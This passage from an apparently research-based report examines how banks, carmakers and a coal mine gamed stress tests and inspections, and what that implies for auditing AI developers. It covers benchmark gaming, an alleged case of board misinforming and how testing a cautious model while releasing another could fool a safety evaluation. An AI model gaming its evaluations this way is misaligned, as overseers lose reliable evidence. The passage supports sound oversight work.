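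Investors apparently expected supervisors to demand less capital from the banks that had gained more from model changes, which is good for shareholders and bad for anyone who has lent the bank money. The evidence is the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default and cost more when investors think default is more likely. Swaps on these banks' debt became more expensive, especially for banks with little spare capital. If investors had instead learned that the banks' loans were safer than they had thought, which could also raise share prices, the swaps should have become cheaper.

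The argument depends heavily on the swap evidence, which is weak. A relation appears only when the analysis lets the effect vary with a bank's spare capital, and even then the main estimate is significant only at the 12% level, while economists usually want 5%. The share-price result is stronger, but it fits both explanations.

### What the study cannot show

The study cannot show intent, because nobody outside the banks knows why any particular model changed. Supervisors also compared the submissions with their own model and discussed the results with the banks before publication, so Niepmann and Stebunovs cannot separate the changes banks made alone from those they negotiated with supervisors.

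The models also did not get worse overall. Niepmann and Stebunovs fed the actual economic figures for 2013 to 2016 into the 2014 and 2016 models, and the later models predicted real loan losses about as well as the earlier ones. A bank that honestly improves its model also changes its projections, but honest improvement does not easily explain why the banks that the new scenario hurt most benefited most from the changes.

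The paper concludes that manipulation "cannot be excluded", while the shorter account says that some banks were "manipulating the results". The evidence better supports the paper's wording. Gaming is the most likely explanation, but the study does not establish that banks misreported.

The banks that changed their models most tended to have had the more accurate models in 2014. Niepmann and Stebunovs suspect that supervisors watched these banks less closely, which may be why the adjustments got past them. These banks also relied more on complex internal models, which leave more room for discretion. Banks with little spare capital improved their models more, probably because supervisors were pressing them. An inspector who concentrates on firms with a poor record could similarly miss gaming at firms with a good one.

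Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, who developed the method, had earlier applied it to the 2011 and 2014 tests and found no bias. But they were looking for loss estimates that favoured banks of a certain size or ownership. That comparison would not reveal retuning by individual banks between one test and the next.

### Low risk estimates on ordinary loans

Stress tests take place every year or two, but banks' internal models affect their capital requirements continuously. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Under Basel II, an international agreement from 2004, large banks may use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula converts that estimate into the loan's weight. A lower estimate raises the capital ratio without any new capital.

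It is hard to prove that a bank's estimate of default risk is too low, because a borrower with a 2% chance of default usually doesn't default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, got round this by comparing the estimates of banks that held shares of the same loan. The borrower's chance of default should be the same whichever bank estimates it. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks at once, and US supervisors collect each large bank's estimate for such loans. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

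Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across whole portfolios, a low-capital bank's estimates of default probability were up to 1 percentage point lower than a high-capital bank's. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change risk-weighted assets by about a third.

Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital report low risk simply because they are more optimistic. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in attitude, and found that banks still reported lower risk when they had less capital. The relation was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. Optimism alone would not produce that gap, but it makes sense if the estimates sent to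 the regulator reflected less of what the banks knew.

Banks can disagree about risk without being biased. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large US banks' estimates of default risk on shared loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the rest, so much of the spread is noise. The evidence for gaming is that banks short of capital tend to make errors in the profitable direction.

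Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, could check estimates against actual defaults. When Germany introduced the Basel II rules, banks moved their loans to internal models in stages. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, and delayed approval until they were comfortable with a model's reliability, according to a Cato Institute research brief also titled *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. For a while, the same bank therefore had some loans under its own models and others under the older, fixed approach. The German study used this by looking at companies that had loans of both kinds from the same bank, as Plosser and Santos describe.

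The internal models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach carried lower risk weights than other loans, even though they had higher default and loss rates. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the loan officers knew about the risk the regulatory model missed. This evidence is indirect, but it is probably the closest this literature comes to showing what banks knew.

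Supervisors had approved every one of those models. The trouble may even have started with approval. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) found that a bank's average risk weight declines after regulators approve its model, and declines more at weakly capitalised banks.

### Under-reported trading risk

Trading desks report a different figure, value at risk, which is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If a bank estimates it honestly and accurately, its losses should exceed the figure on two or three of the about 250 trading days in a year. The Basel rules raised the capital requirement for trading once a bank had more than four such days in a year.

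A bank that under-reports its trading risk can hold less capital immediately but risks a penalty later. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied US, Canadian and European banks and found that after a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported risk figure more often in the next quarter. Falling equity and large trading losses also occur together in a market panic, when even a model built in good faith performs badly. To separate under-reporting from the effects of a panic, Begley and colleagues used jumps in the penalty schedule, which change what a bank gains by under-reporting but don't affect the market. They found more under-reporting where the gain was larger.

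This is the calculation from the previous section, where the penalty F is now the extra capital requirement. Sizova (2022, *Banks' Next Top Model*) collected data on banks' revisions of their risk models and concluded that actual penalties give banks only weak incentives to improve a model and don't deter misreporting.

### Preparing for the test date

A bank can also make its balance sheet look stronger for a test without changing its models, an old practice known as window dressing. In the US, Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and Tehranian (2020) compared banks just above and below the size at which the Federal Reserve's tests applied, using data up to 2013. The tested banks cut dividends and share buybacks below those of the untested banks in the quarter before a test, but paid out more than the untested banks in other quarters. They also spent more on lobbying once they crossed the size threshold,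 though nobody has shown that this led to easier tests.

A top-down test does not prevent this, and European banks, whose tests are mainly bottom-up, do something similar. *Gaming the Test?* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) uses confidential supervisory data on the 2021 and 2023 tests, which covered 79 and 95 banks. Each test started from the banks' books on 31 December. The EBA published its method in November and its scenarios in late January, so banks knew the date and the rules before they knew the scenario. In the quarter before the test, the tested banks' core capital ratios rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to similar untested banks. The banks that later scored worst raised theirs by as much as 2 percentage points, while the best scorers made no noticeable change.

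The banks raised their capital ratios mainly by cutting risk-weighted assets by about 5%, and the effect faded before the test ended. Weak banks could anticipate the test, since 40% to 50% of those in the bottom quarter in one test were there again in the next. Barbieri and colleagues also checked that the rise was larger than banks' usual year-end window dressing.

The comparison is imperfect because European supervisors test almost all the largest banks, so even after matching, the tested banks were about 18 times as large as the untested ones. Also, a bank that really sells risky assets is safer for as long as it stays out of them, so its test result is misleading only to the extent that it takes the risk back afterwards.

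### Did the tests still restrain the banks?

Some people who have looked at bank stress tests as a model for regulating AI conclude, with good evidence, that banks have largely failed to game them. Large banks have failed US tests and had to raise capital or give up planned payouts. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan, blocking the larger payouts it wanted, and the bank's market value fell by about 6%. If gaming the tests were easy, one of the largest banks in the country would presumably have done so.

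Schneider, Strahan and Yang looked for signs that the Federal Reserve went easy on large banks, and found instead that a large bank was more likely to fail the stress test than a smaller one with the same performance in the Federal Reserve's model. In Britain, the sociologist Nathan Coombs interviewed staff at the Bank of England and at the banks it tests, and found that the banks took each scenario seriously and adapted their responses to it.

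The evidence on favouritism is mixed. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, Bird and co-authors (2015) found that the Federal Reserve seemed to tilt its published projections in favour of large banks and against poorly capitalised ones. Large banks may also have started out with more risk for their size, in which case a higher failure rate would not prove that the test was harsher on them. But all of this concerns the supervisor's leniency, and even a strict supervisor can receive doctored numbers.

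Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different tests in mind. The reassuring evidence comes mainly from top-down US tests, where banks cannot adjust the model, while the worrying evidence comes mainly from European tests and internal risk models, where they can. Window dressing occurs in both settings. Citigroup's case is less relevant than it looks, because its projected capital was above the minimum and the Federal Reserve objected instead to the quality of its planning, which a lower loss projection would not have fixed.

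The two sides also measure different outcomes, since one looks at whether banks changed their numbers and the other at whether they escaped the constraint. Suppose a bank uses a convenient model that reduces its loss in a stress test from 4 percentage points of its capital ratio to 3.8. The bank has gamed the test, but the test still restrains it almost as much. That is roughly the position of the average bank in the 2016 study, if it started with a ratio of 12%. For the ten banks with the largest effect, the same calculation reduces the loss from 4 points to 2.2, and it is hard to say that the test was working as intended.

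A stress test can make banks safer even if they game it. Kok and colleagues (2023) studied the same 2016 European test and found that participating banks reduced their credit risk afterwards, compared with banks that did not take part. The effect was stronger where supervisors had questioned a bank more intensively. Some of the benefit seems to have come from the questioning, whether or not banks gamed the published figures.

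Banks seem to have gamed stress tests with some success, but not enough to make the tests worthless. Gaming makes the tests less useful for judging whether the banking system as a whole can survive a recession, though probably not by much. It can badly mislead a supervisor who relies on a bank's own projection to set that bank's dividend.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The costliest failure of a stress test had little to do with gaming. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from US lenders and guarantee investors against default. In 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), began testing every quarter whether they could survive ten years of bad housing markets. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that if the companies could pass the test, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

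Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met the capital requirement set by their stress test in all 24 quarters in which the rule applied. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and their rescue cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the predicted rate. By 2008, about 2.5% of loans were defaulting within two years, against a forecast of about 0.5%.

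Keeping the model current would have helped a lot. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same equation every quarter with newer loans, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half. With extra variables such as local unemployment, the test would have shown a shortage of capital about a year before it did.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO much for that, since almost nobody, including the credit rating agencies, foresaw such a fall. They are more critical of its assumption that prices would rise for the first ten quarters of the hypothetical crisis, because new loans are especially likely to default in their early years. With the real path of prices and an updated model, the test would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006.

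Another problem was that the test covered only the loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them, however good its model was.

Why did OFHEO leave the model alone? Frame and colleagues suggest that the law was partly responsible. It required OFHEO to disclose the model fully, and OFHEO published every equation and parameter in the government's official journal, so any material change meant a cumbersome official procedure. (Whether the Federal Reserve should publish its own models is a live dispute.)

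A fixed, public model is also easier to game. The companies could have bought loans whose risks the model ignored, such as those to borrowers with poor credit scores or without proof of income. They did buy some loans with little documentation. But when Frame and colleagues added credit scores and documentation to the model, its forecasts barely improved. This is evidence that the companies didn't deliberately exploit those two gaps, at least not on a scale that would explain the failure.

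In 2005, however, OFHEO forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that its capital had been below the legal minimum in some quarters of 2002 and 2003 when it had appeared to comply. Those errors came years before the collapse, and they don't explain why the model failed to predict the defaults of 2007 and 2008. Even with honest accounts, both companies would have passed, because the model was outdated and the scenario was mild.

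### What European supervisors have changed

European supervisors have taken over some of the modelling from banks since 2016. The EBA moved projections of fee income to a common model for the 2023 test, and in 2025 did the same for net interest income, most banks' largest source of revenue. Banks still project their own credit losses, where Niepmann and Stebunovs found the adjustments.

Supervisors have also attached consequences to how a bank conducts the exercise. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) explains that the projected fall in capital helps determine how much extra capital the ECB expects a bank to hold, while the quality of the bank's work affects how the ECB rates its governance and risk management in its yearly assessment. A bank that submits careless or implausible projections may therefore receive a worse assessment even if its final number looks good.

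The ECB sometimes adds top-down calculations of its own. *Beyond the single bank* (Rodriguez d'Acri and Shaw, 2025) introduces studies that use the ECB's models to extend the 2025 stress test results to additional risks and to judge how severe the scenario was. Supervisors can also make a bank hold more capital when they find faults in its internal risk model. Most of that extra capital is due to a small number of severe faults, largely in how banks handle the data behind the model, so the data is a good place to start looking.

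It is too early to say how well all this works. According to Finadium's *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock*, 96 banks projected losses of €628 billion in the 2025 adverse scenario, up from €548 billion in 2023, but their capital fell by less than in earlier tests. Higher income could explain that, and so could models chosen to give favourable results. We can't tell which from the totals alone, so someone would have to repeat the exercise of swapping models, scenarios and loans between 2023 and 2025.

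In 2026 the ECB tried a reverse stress test, in which it fixed the loss of capital in advance and asked each bank which events could cause it. Banks therefore had nothing to gain by understating their losses. Newsquawk's *ECB 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* reports that the exercise exposed weaknesses in banks' own stress-testing frameworks. It adds that such tests have no pass mark and have historically had little direct effect on capital requirements. A bank can still make itself look safe by naming only far-fetched disasters, so supervisors have to judge whether its scenarios are plausible.

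## How other firms have cheated tests and inspections

The bank studies show that loss estimates moved in a direction that suited the banks, but they can't show whether anyone intended this. The evidence on intent is much better for the three firms in this section, because investigators read internal documents and interviewed staff. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that polluted much more on the road than in laboratory tests. Staff at the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu falsified safety test records to meet deadlines. Managers at a West Virginia coal mine hid hazards from inspectors.

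### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, was about to become much stricter. Supervisors realised that they could not meet the new limit with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so engineers working under them wrote software to cheat the emissions test. Volkswagen admitted this in a 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice.

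Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, using a published schedule of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected the schedule, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and a car could emit up to 35 times the permitted NOx. Under US law, such software is a *defeat device*. In larger engines from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, the software used less of the urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust, which allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services.

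Volkswagen engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. A supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They presented this theory to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators that it was an improvement.

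The cheating came to light because engineers from West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions outside the laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). Two of the cars also took the standard test in the laboratory of the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The paper does not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The limit was about 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre.

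| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | No result reported | At or below the limit, except in hills (about 10 times) |

Innocent explanations did not fit the results well. A cold engine usually emits more NOx, but the road tests began with warm engines, so they should have produced less NOx than the laboratory test. The first car emitted 19% to 97% more NOx on runs when its soot filter was cleaning itself, which is far too little to explain a 15-fold excess. A careless road test could still have missed the problem, because the second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a long drive to Seattle and back but stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway under cruise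 control.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Their project had received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Regulators needed another 18 months to get an admission. The California regulator asked increasingly detailed questions, and Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In March 2015 Audi employees told the regulator that their larger engines did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved those cars for sale the next day. Pressure on Volkswagen grew when regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. The company formally admitted the defeat device two weeks later. Meanwhile,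 about 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered.

The scheme lasted nine years and covered about 585,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The Local reported that the company paid a further $17.5 billion. Supervisors knew in April 2014 that the fines could be substantial, because a task force had briefed one of them, but they kept hiding the software.

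More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped. They would have raised the chance of inspection, q, but the chance of detection, d, was close to zero for any test that followed the published schedule. Follow-up tests of customers' cars and the Environmental Protection Agency's checks on a few dozen vehicles a year had found nothing wrong.

### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, makes small cars and prided itself on developing them quickly. In April 2023 it disclosed that staff had cut notches into the door linings of cars used for side-impact tests, so that the plastic would not break into sharp edges. The cars it sold did not have these notches. The company had learned of this from a whistleblower, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*.

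Daihatsu then appointed an outside committee under Makoto Kaiami, a former judge. It interviewed 147 people, searched the electronic files of 37 and received survey answers from 3,642. The committee's summary, *調査報告書（概要版）* (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023), lists 174 further irregularities. In 143 of them staff put false information in a test report, in 28 they tampered with the car or the test equipment, and in three they manipulated the underlying data. The oldest irregularity dated from 1989, and they became more common from 2014. They affected 64 models, including some sold under the Toyota name, and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

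In one set of side-impact tests, staff fired the airbags with a timer because the electronic unit that should have fired them did not exist yet. In another case, they tested a headrest only on the passenger's side and reported the result as the driver's. In 1998, a government examiner came to witness a frontal crash test. After the crash, staff replaced the data on the measuring system with data they had prepared from a rehearsal, then gave the examiner the printout.

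Most of the cars would apparently have passed an honest test. Daihatsu reviewed 142 irregularities in cars made for Japan and concluded that 141 had no effect on compliance, according to a notice from Japan's transport ministry, *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023). The possible exception concerned whether doors would unlock after a side collision. Daihatsu did this review itself, although Toyota says an outside testing firm confirmed the other results. Some of the false entries hid a test that was too hard. In one pedestrian test, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, and staff recorded a lower speed to avoid having to explain it.

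The test staff were usually right that the car was safe, which made cheating easier to justify. An AI developer's staff could reason the same way about a model they are sure is harmless. They might be right nearly every time, but the inspector would have no record to use to find the cases where they were wrong.

The committee blamed Daihatsu's schedule for each car, which assumed nothing would go wrong and put certification last, so every earlier delay cut into the time for tests. To save money, the company also supplied few cars for crash tests, which destroy them. Kaiami described the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven", according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*.

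With rare exceptions, the committee found that nobody above the level of group leader was involved in the cheating. Staff didn't expect help from managers, who knew too little about testing. Even so, Kaiami and colleagues put the main blame on executives, who had pushed for speed without considering that it might lead to cheating. In 2019 and 2020, employees told a meeting attended by top management that certification cars would match production cars only if the schedule were longer, and they got two extra weeks.

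### The Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) investigated.

The law required the company to check the mine for hazards before and during every shift and to record them in a book open to inspectors and miners. Page, Watkins and colleagues found in the official report, *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, that the company recorded some hazards only in its internal production and maintenance reports. On 1 March 2010, for example, a maintenance report recorded that the coal-cutting machine had run for the rest of a shift with eight water sprays removed. The sprays cool hot streaks on the rock that can ignite methane. The next day, a production report recorded methane at 1.5% and a stoppage to clear it. Neither hazard is in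 the official book. Five weeks later, the same machine, which had worn cutting bits and seven missing spray nozzles, probably ignited the methane that set off the explosion, according to MSHA.

The Upper Big Branch mine could legally keep a second set of books, as MSHA's coal administrator pointed out in Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books*, but it broke the law by leaving hazards out of the official set.

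The company also broke the law by warning staff of inspections. Security guards alerted the mine when inspectors drove onto the property, and dispatchers passed the message underground. Foremen then fixed what they could. Some had air diverted to the section the inspector was heading for from places where other miners were working. If there was no time to correct a hazard, the foreman stopped production, so the inspector never saw the section at work.

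Constant pressure to produce coal was behind this. Foremen had to account for every stoppage, and a senior official suspended a foreman who had spent an hour or two repairing the ventilation. Miners told investigators that they would lose their jobs if they complained. MSHA's free hotline had received no complaint about the mine since June 2006.

It is unclear how long the concealment lasted. The earliest production report that investigators quoted is from September 2009, but miners described the warnings as routine. Investigators uncovered the full extent of the concealment only after the explosion, through 269 interviews and some 88,000 pages of documents.

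In October 2011 a jury convicted Hughie Elbert Stover, the mine's head of security, of lying to investigators about the warnings and of ordering a miner to get rid of documents. The superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to impede MSHA. In 2015 another jury convicted Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanour. He received a year in prison, according to a CNN headline listed in US Deadly Events' *2010 — April 5, Gas Explosion, Upper Big Branch Coal Mine*. The company that had bought Massey agreed to a $209.5 million settlement, including $10.8 million in civil penalties related to the mine, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Upper Big Branch Mine Disaster*.

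The company's concealment made the inspectors' job harder, but they could have learned a good deal from the records they were allowed to see. The official book listed more than 75 hazards in one part of the mine between January and March 2010, and only six were marked as corrected. In fiscal 2009, the inspectors themselves had issued more orders for serious negligence there than at any other US coal mine. MSHA (2012), a review of the agency's own enforcement, emphasises the concealment, but MSHA had an obvious interest in doing so because its inspectors had spent hundreds of hours in the mine.

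### What exposed the cheating, and what could have exposed it sooner

An independent measurement exposed Volkswagen, an insider exposed Daihatsu and a disaster exposed Massey. In all three cases, many employees had known for years, but telling someone seemed dangerous or useless. Volkswagen's engineers complained to the supervisors who wanted the software. Daihatsu's internal hotline received 1,968 reports between 2011 and mid-2023, but none revealed the falsified tests. The company often asked departments to investigate their own problems, which may explain why staff didn't trust the hotline.

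Insiders also help expose ordinary corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose them than investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could receive a financial reward.

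An inspector can't count on a whistleblower, but in each case could have compared two records that should have agreed.

| Firm | What the regulator received | What to compare it with | What the comparison would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | A list of the functions that alter emission controls | The engine software, or emissions on the road | An undeclared function; NOx far above the limit |
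| Daihatsu | Test reports for certification | The laboratory's own reports and raw data | Results for the wrong seat; altered speeds and tyre pressures |
| Massey | The official hazard book | Production reports and gas-detector logs | Missing hazards; checks without a working detector |
| Massey | Accident reports | The mine's own accident records | An injury rate of 10.2 in 2009, reported as 5.8 |

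Some of these comparisons are much easier than others. At Daihatsu, anyone who had both reports could have found many of the false entries, but for most crash tests one department ran the test and wrote both documents, and nobody else compared them. At Upper Big Branch, one examiner's gas detector had been off for more than two weeks before the explosion, so he could not have taken adequate air readings in that time. Reading Volkswagen's software would have been harder than testing the car on the road, partly because the engineers called the cheating code an "acoustic function".

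Each comparison also misses different tricks. A road test would not reveal a falsified crash report if the car is safe, and comparing documents would not reveal the timer that fired Daihatsu's airbags if both documents omitted it. The 1998 crash test shows that an inspector needs to control the data as well as watch the test. At an AI developer, an inspector could compare the system card with the evaluation logs, but would also need to know that the logs are complete and that the tested model is the one customers use.

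### The firms that nobody caught

These cases are famous because somebody detected them, so we can't use them to estimate how common cheating is. They may also be misleading about how cheating comes to light. Even if employees expose many of the known frauds, we can't infer how many employees keep quiet about the others.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. These companies had to find new auditors, who examined them unusually closely, as did regulators, investors and journalists. Frauds that had begun earlier were therefore more likely to come out.

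Detected fraud was three times as common among Andersen's former clients, which came under this closer scrutiny, as among ordinary companies, as Dyck explains in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny was a third as likely to detect it. Even if the closer scrutiny caught every fraud, ordinary scrutiny would therefore catch at most one in three. On this basis, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year.

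The estimate's weak point is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, closer scrutiny would only have doubled the chance of detection. Ordinary scrutiny might then detect as many as half of all frauds, and the estimated fraud rate would fall from 10% to about 7%. However, the new auditors surely missed some frauds, which would make the true rate higher.

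Neither figure applies to AI developers. Securities fraud means deceiving investors, and nobody has made a similar estimate for safety tests. A few companies with young safety procedures may cheat more or less often than thousands of listed firms. The study's method is more useful here than its number. The method is to examine some firms much more closely than usual, whether or not anyone suspects them, and see how much more cheating turns up. Researchers have done something similar with pollution, by re-measuring it at factories that auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had already checked and by looking at air quality on days when official monitors were off.

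## What AI developers have done with their own safety procedures

Nobody with the power to demand records has yet published an examination of an AI developer like the ones that exposed Volkswagen, Daihatsu and Massey. The public record consists mostly of what developers published, what employees told reporters and what outside researchers pieced together. It therefore covers broken promises fairly well, since anyone can check them against a date, but it reveals little about misreporting because proving that usually takes internal documents.

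There is no public proof that a leading AI developer falsified a safety evaluation result. Most known problems are weakened commitments, late disclosure or weak practice. That is only mildly reassuring, since Volkswagen's record also looked clean in 2013, when it was already cheating on emissions tests.

### The closest cases to misreporting

The best-documented case of a developer gaming a test involved a public chatbot ranking, not a safety test. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Meta had earned that ranking with an unreleased "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which it mentioned in small print. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

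Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Even if all 27 were equally good, picking the one with the highest score would still raise the result by about two standard deviations of the measurement error.

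A developer could game a safety evaluation by testing a cautious version of its model and releasing a more helpful one, much as Daihatsu crash-tested cars with notched door linings and sold cars without the notches.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, made a more serious allegation in a podcast the following May. She said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, answered that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders can't check either account.

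### Commitments that developers dropped or weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported from six unnamed sources that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that safety had lost out to products. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Altman, however, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Because the promise had no yearly schedule, it was hard to say when OpenAI had broken it.

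Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times, and two of the changes made the policy easier to comply with. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next class of models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic describes this as a clarification of scope in its list of revisions. About a week after the change, it announced that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, drew attention to the timing. A developer that falls short of its own standard can improve its security or weaken the standard, and weakening the standard is easier.

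The change of February 2026 went much further. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals. Voss reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cited competitive pressure and the need for flexibility in an interview with Time. He argued that a pause by one careful company would help nobody if its competitors carried on.

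That argument has some merit, but it applied equally well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when keeping it became difficult. Voss also connects the change with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but the only evidence offered for a link is that the two happened at about the same time. Anthropic still delayed training a model nine months after dropping the rule, but by then the decision was left to management.

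Other frameworks explicitly allow a developer to relax its commitments in response to what competitors do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said more loosely that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

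The argument for these clauses is that a second unsafe model adds little risk once the first is available. This is plausible for a single danger such as help with a known pathogen, where the user needs only one source. It is much weaker for a model that might act on its own, because each such model is a new source of danger. Even with OpenAI's conditions, the least careful frontier developer determines how far every developer with such a clause may lower its safeguards. No developer has announced using one.

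### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

SB 53 made large developers' own frameworks binding in January 2026, and the first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity, the second-highest level in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use of the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

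OpenAI did not claim to have these safeguards. It said in its system card that they were needed only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously for long periods, and that this model had not shown such autonomy. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it would clarify it. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led public rankings for long autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

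The facts are mostly agreed, and the dispute is about what one passage means. The critics seem to have the better reading, because if a framework says a High rating requires a safeguard, a system card should not add a second condition. But the developer described its interpretation openly at release, so this looks like a possible breach rather than misreporting. California's attorney general declined at the time to confirm or deny an investigation, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the dispute since.

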